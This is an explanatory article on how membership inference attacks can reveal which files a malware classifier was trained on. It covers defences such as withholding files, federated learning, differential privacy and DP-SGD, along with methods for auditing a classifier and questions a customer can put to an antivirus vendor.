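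Duplicates made SELENA less effective. An attack found 13.8% of wrongly labelled images when they had no added duplicate and 52.7% when a correctly labelled copy might also be in the training set. SELENA did not use a model's output for any image that model had trained on, but it could use the same model's output for the copy, which leaked the wrong label. A vendor therefore has to check for duplicates across different labels as well as within one family.

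How much more malware the classifier misses probably depends on how aggressively the vendor removes variants from the training data. A classifier learns little more from two nearly identical files than from one, but a thousand variants can show which parts of a malware family change and which stay the same.

### Leaving confidential files out

If a file never enters the training set, no attack can correctly identify it as a member, whatever access the attacker has. An attacker may still identify the company from a related file, and removing some files can expose others that were hidden among them. The main drawback of withholding files is more false alarms on similar software, because the classifier has fewer examples of what is normal. The company that withholds its programs would probably get most of these false alarms itself.

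In June 2026, Massidda and colleagues published an Android detector that avoids collecting users' data. It examines only the app package, using Drebin features and a support vector machine with two thresholds. It labels an app benign if its score is below the lower threshold and malicious if its score is above the upper one. It sends apps that score between the two to a sandbox that contains no real user's data.

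Massidda and colleagues trained the detector on older apps and tested it on 4,760 from the last quarter of 2025. It deferred 6.7% of them and detected 87% of the malware among the rest, and 12% of the apps it flagged were benign. The sandbox was much less reliable. When a person operated the apps, it marked 40 of 50 deferred malicious apps as malicious or suspicious, but also 39 of 50 benign ones. When nobody operated them, it marked only 11 of the malicious apps. The researchers didn't train a version on users' data for comparison, so the results don't show how much protecting privacy reduced the detector's accuracy.

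The design could also leak information without any membership attack. Drebin's features include network addresses written in an app's code, and the chosen settings allow features that occur in just one training app. If the model came with its feature list, anyone who opened the list might be able to read an internal server address. Requiring every feature to occur in, say, 100 apps would prevent this, but the detector would lose clues to rare malware.

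### Training without collecting the files

In federated learning, customers keep their files and send the vendor only their updates to a shared model. Massidda and colleagues report that published federated Android detectors were about as accurate as ones trained centrally. But federated learning needs complex infrastructure and puts extra work on customers' devices.

This protects files from the vendor's staff and from theft of the vendor's collection. It doesn't stop outsiders from attacking the finished model, because the model has still learned from the files. It can also create a new opportunity for attack, because a server that sees one company's update can see the effect of that company's files alone. Massidda and colleagues describe an Android system that uses cryptography to combine the updates so that the server can't reconstruct any single one.

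### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much one training file can affect the result. If two training sets are identical except that only one contains the invoicing program, the probability of any outcome after training on either set is at most e^ε times its probability after training on the other, plus δ. One such outcome is that the attack flags the program. A larger ε (epsilon) means a weaker guarantee, and δ is a small allowance, often 0.00001.

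For a membership attack, the probability of a flag is the true-positive rate if the program was in the training set and the false-positive rate if it wasn't. Therefore:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The bound applies to any attack, even one by someone who has the full model and every other training file. The next table ignores δ, which would add only 0.001 percentage points. Its last column gives the accuracy that *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) lists for image classifiers trained with DP-SGD, the standard private training method.

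| ε | Most members an attack can find at 0.1% false positives | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 56.4% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 65.9% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 73.5% |
| 8 | No useful limit | 81.4% |

At ε = 8, the formula gives a limit of 298%, which rules out nothing because it is above 100%. At ε = 1, a flag can multiply the odds of membership by at most about 2.7, so a criminal group that was 50% sure the vendor had its tool could become at most 73% sure.

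The guarantee covers one file, and related files weaken it. Suppose the vendor has ten versions of the invoicing program, and its training method has a pure guarantee (δ = 0) of ε = 1. Adding each version can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e, so adding all ten can change it by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000. The guarantee for the group is therefore only ε = 10, which is too weak to prevent an attacker from learning whether the vendor has the company's software. To restore ε = 1 for the group, the vendor would need ε = 0.1 for each file, or a training method that treats all of one customer's files as a single unit.

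Privacy loss also accumulates across releases. If a vendor trains twelve monthly models on the same file, each with ε = 1, simple addition gives ε = 12 for the year, though more careful accounting can give a lower total. The guarantee does not hide facts about the whole collection, such as the share of files from one toolchain.

Limiting the influence of one file also limits how much the vendor can learn from it. Suppose a classifier would pass the invoicing program only 5% of the time, and the vendor adds the program to the training set to correct the false alarm. With ε = 1, the new model would pass it at most 13.6% of the time. The vendor would have to use an allowlist instead, and an outsider who could read the list might learn more from it than from the model.

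### How private training works

Ordinary training repeatedly calculates a gradient, which shows how to adjust the model's numbers to reduce its error. DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, changes this process so that no single file has much influence:

1. Select a random batch of training files and calculate a separate gradient for each one.
2. Clip each gradient. If its length exceeds a limit C, shrink it to C without changing its direction.
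3. Add the clipped gradients together, then add random noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σC.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the model.
5. Calculate how much privacy all the steps so far have used, and stop before ε passes the chosen limit.

Suppose C is 1 and an unusual in-house program has a gradient of length 50. Clipping reduces the length to 1, and with σ = 1 the noise in each number is as large as the program's maximum contribution. But if 1,000 files from a common malware family have gradients of length 0.5 that all point in the same direction, their sum has length 500. The model can therefore still learn the family's pattern while the noise obscures the single program.

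*Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) gives the rough formula ε ≈ B√T/(σN), where B is the batch size, T the number of steps, σ the noise level and N the number of training files. If a vendor has 100 times as many files and goes through them the same number of times with the same batch size and noise, T also rises 100-fold. √T then rises only 10-fold, so ε falls to about a tenth. A large antivirus company could therefore get a much better privacy guarantee than a researcher with 50,000 photographs. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues likewise conclude that good privacy and nearly normal accuracy are often possible with enough data and computation.

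*A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (2022), however, judged the accuracy losses at ε of 1 or less unacceptable. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024) adds that DP-SGD takes extra time and memory. In malware classification, accuracy would probably drop most for small families, because limiting what a model can learn from each file also limits what it can learn from a handful of files. DP-SGD suits neural networks such as MalConv, but boosted trees would need a different private method.

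### What weak privacy settings achieve

Some companies use values of ε far too high to give a useful guarantee, in the hope that the noise will still stop real attacks. This often worked on CIFAR-10. Aerni and colleagues trained a DP-SGD model with 88% accuracy and ε above 3,000. HAMP, the best of the five other defences, leaked ten times as much at slightly lower accuracy. A second DP-SGD model had 91% accuracy and ε above 100 million, and defences of similar accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much. But at about 92% accuracy, DP-SGD no longer protected the most exposed images. The researchers suggest that a model may have to memorise some rare examples to reach the highest accuracy.

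A later test on plant genes was less encouraging. In a 2025 exercise organised by NIST, participants attacked federated models that predicted the colour of soybean seed coats from 125,767 gene variants. In *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026), one participant, de Carvalho Bertoli, combined seven attack models with the target model's loss. He measured error rates on one client's model, using 13 members and 103 non-members.

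At ε = 200, his attack found 4 of the 13 members at a false-positive rate of about 1%, while a simplified LiRA found none. A vendor that tested only with the weaker attack would have thought the model safe. At ε = 10, neither attack found any members, even at 3% false positives. With only 13 members, these rates are very imprecise, but they show that ε = 200 can leave some records exposed.

In simulated federated training, accuracy fell from about 93% without differential privacy to between 80% and 85% at ε = 200. At the stronger setting, ε = 10, it was between 16% and 47%, when guessing would give 25%. The models were trained on few records with a huge number of features, which encourages memorisation and makes private training harder. A vendor with millions of files should face a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy. The gap between this result and Aerni and colleagues' also shows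 why a vendor can't judge a weak setting by ε alone. In 2020, *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* had already described protection at large values of ε as plausible but "far from certain".

### Private malware classifiers

A few researchers have trained Android malware detectors with differential privacy. In *Differential Privacy Preservation for Graph-based Federated Learning under Malware Attacks*, Amjath and Henna used maps of how the functions in an app call one another. Their dataset contained 2,500 apps, 500 of them benign. Accuracy was 70.4% at ε = 5, 80% at ε = 12 and 92.2% at ε = 20, compared with 90.0% without differential privacy.

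The paper recommends an ε between 12 and 18, but the privacy guarantee at those values places no limit on an attack at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It includes no membership attack to test whether they help in practice. Four-fifths of the apps were malicious, so if the model only had to separate malicious from benign apps, calling every app malicious would also be about 80% accurate. The private model's apparent gain at ε = 20 is only 11 of the 500 test apps, which could easily be chance.

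Nawshin, Unal and colleagues (2024) report far better results in *AI-powered malware detection with Differential Privacy for zero trust security*. Their neural network classified Android apps from static features with 97.8% to 99.2% accuracy at values of ε from 0.1 to 1. They describe adding noise to the training data, whereas DP-SGD adds it to the gradients. By the formula they give, ε = 0.5 with δ = 0.00001 requires noise with a standard deviation 9.7 times the most that one file can change the protected result. If that result is the file's own row of features, the noise would swamp the features, and such high accuracy would be surprising.

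*Assuring privacy of AI-powered community driven Android code vulnerability detection* reports another small loss, for a model that finds security flaws in app code. The model kept its original 96% accuracy with ε between 1 and 1.5. These results make private malware detection look possible, but none includes the rate of missed malware at 0.1% false alarms, which a vendor would need to know. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) points out that researchers have paid little attention to whether results in this field can be reproduced.

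### Auditing a classifier

An organisation that trains its own classifier can test it more thoroughly than an outsider can, because it has the training files and can retrain the model. For a fair test, the non-members should be files chosen at random from the same weeks as the training data and held back from training.

Dodd and colleagues offer a quick check that needs no shadow models. The auditor finds a loss that almost no training file exceeds, then counts the share of held-back files that exceed it. For image classifiers with a long tail of high losses on new data, this share predicts how many members LiRA would find at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points. The check can therefore catch a badly overfitted model, but it can't distinguish a leak of 1% from one of 3% or identify the exposed files.

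Aerni and colleagues' method gives a better measure of the worst cases. Adapted to malware, it has four steps:

1. Choose about 500 canaries that resemble the files most at risk, such as in-house programs with few relatives and harmless programs that earlier versions flagged. They should differ from one another, because a model can learn what similar canaries have in common instead of memorising each one.
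2. Train 64 models on the rest of the collection, adding each canary to a random half of them.
3. Attack each model in turn, using the other 63 as shadow models. Adapt the attack to the defence, for example by using only verdicts if the product hides its scores.
4. Calculate the true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives for the canaries alone.

This produces 32,000 guesses, 16,000 of them about non-members, so the auditor can allow 16 false flags. The training would take about eight days on a laptop for boosted trees.

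The same figures can show that a privacy claim is wrong. If an attack finds 10% of the canaries at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the bound means that ε must be at least ln(100), or about 4.6. A vendor that claimed ε = 1 would need to look for an error. A low result is weaker evidence that a claim is correct, because a better attack might find more canaries.

### What to ask a vendor

Customers usually can't run such an audit on a commercial product, so they have to rely on the vendor's answers. The most useful questions are specific:

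- Do you train on files that customers submit, and can we refuse this but keep cloud scanning?
- Which other companies receive our files, and may they train on them?
- Do any models trained on customers' files run on other customers' machines, and what scores or explanations do they show?
- If we ask you to delete a file, do you also retrain the models that used it?
- What share of your most exposed test files could an attack identify at 0.1% false positives, and which attack did you use?
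- If you use differential privacy, what are ε and δ, do they cover one file or all of a customer's files, and do they include every release?

The last question needs a detailed answer. Ponomareva and colleagues say it is critical to report privacy guarantees fully and consistently. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* proposes a method that reached 83.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, compared with 56.4% for DP-SGD, but it provides weaker protection at the same ε. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) corrects the analysis of DP-SGD, so a customer should also ask how the vendor calculated its ε.

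### Which files to withhold

A file is worth withholding if outsiders could link it to the organisation and would learn something useful from its presence in a training set. In-house programs, installers built for a single client and confidential documents often meet both conditions, but popular software doesn't.

An organisation that withholds its own programs can prevent many of the resulting false alarms with a local allowlist. Listing exact hashes is safest, but someone has to update the list after every build. Trusting the organisation's signing certificate takes less work, but if the certificate is stolen, malware signed with it would also get through. Developers can reduce the harm from accidental uploads by keeping passwords and server addresses out of the program file.

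Malware from a break-in is a harder case, because other customers may need protection from it. Investigators can send it to the vendor privately and ask for a signature without letting the vendor share the file or train on it. If even a new signature might alert the intruders, investigators can delay the request until they have removed the intruders from the network, but other organisations remain exposed in the meantime.
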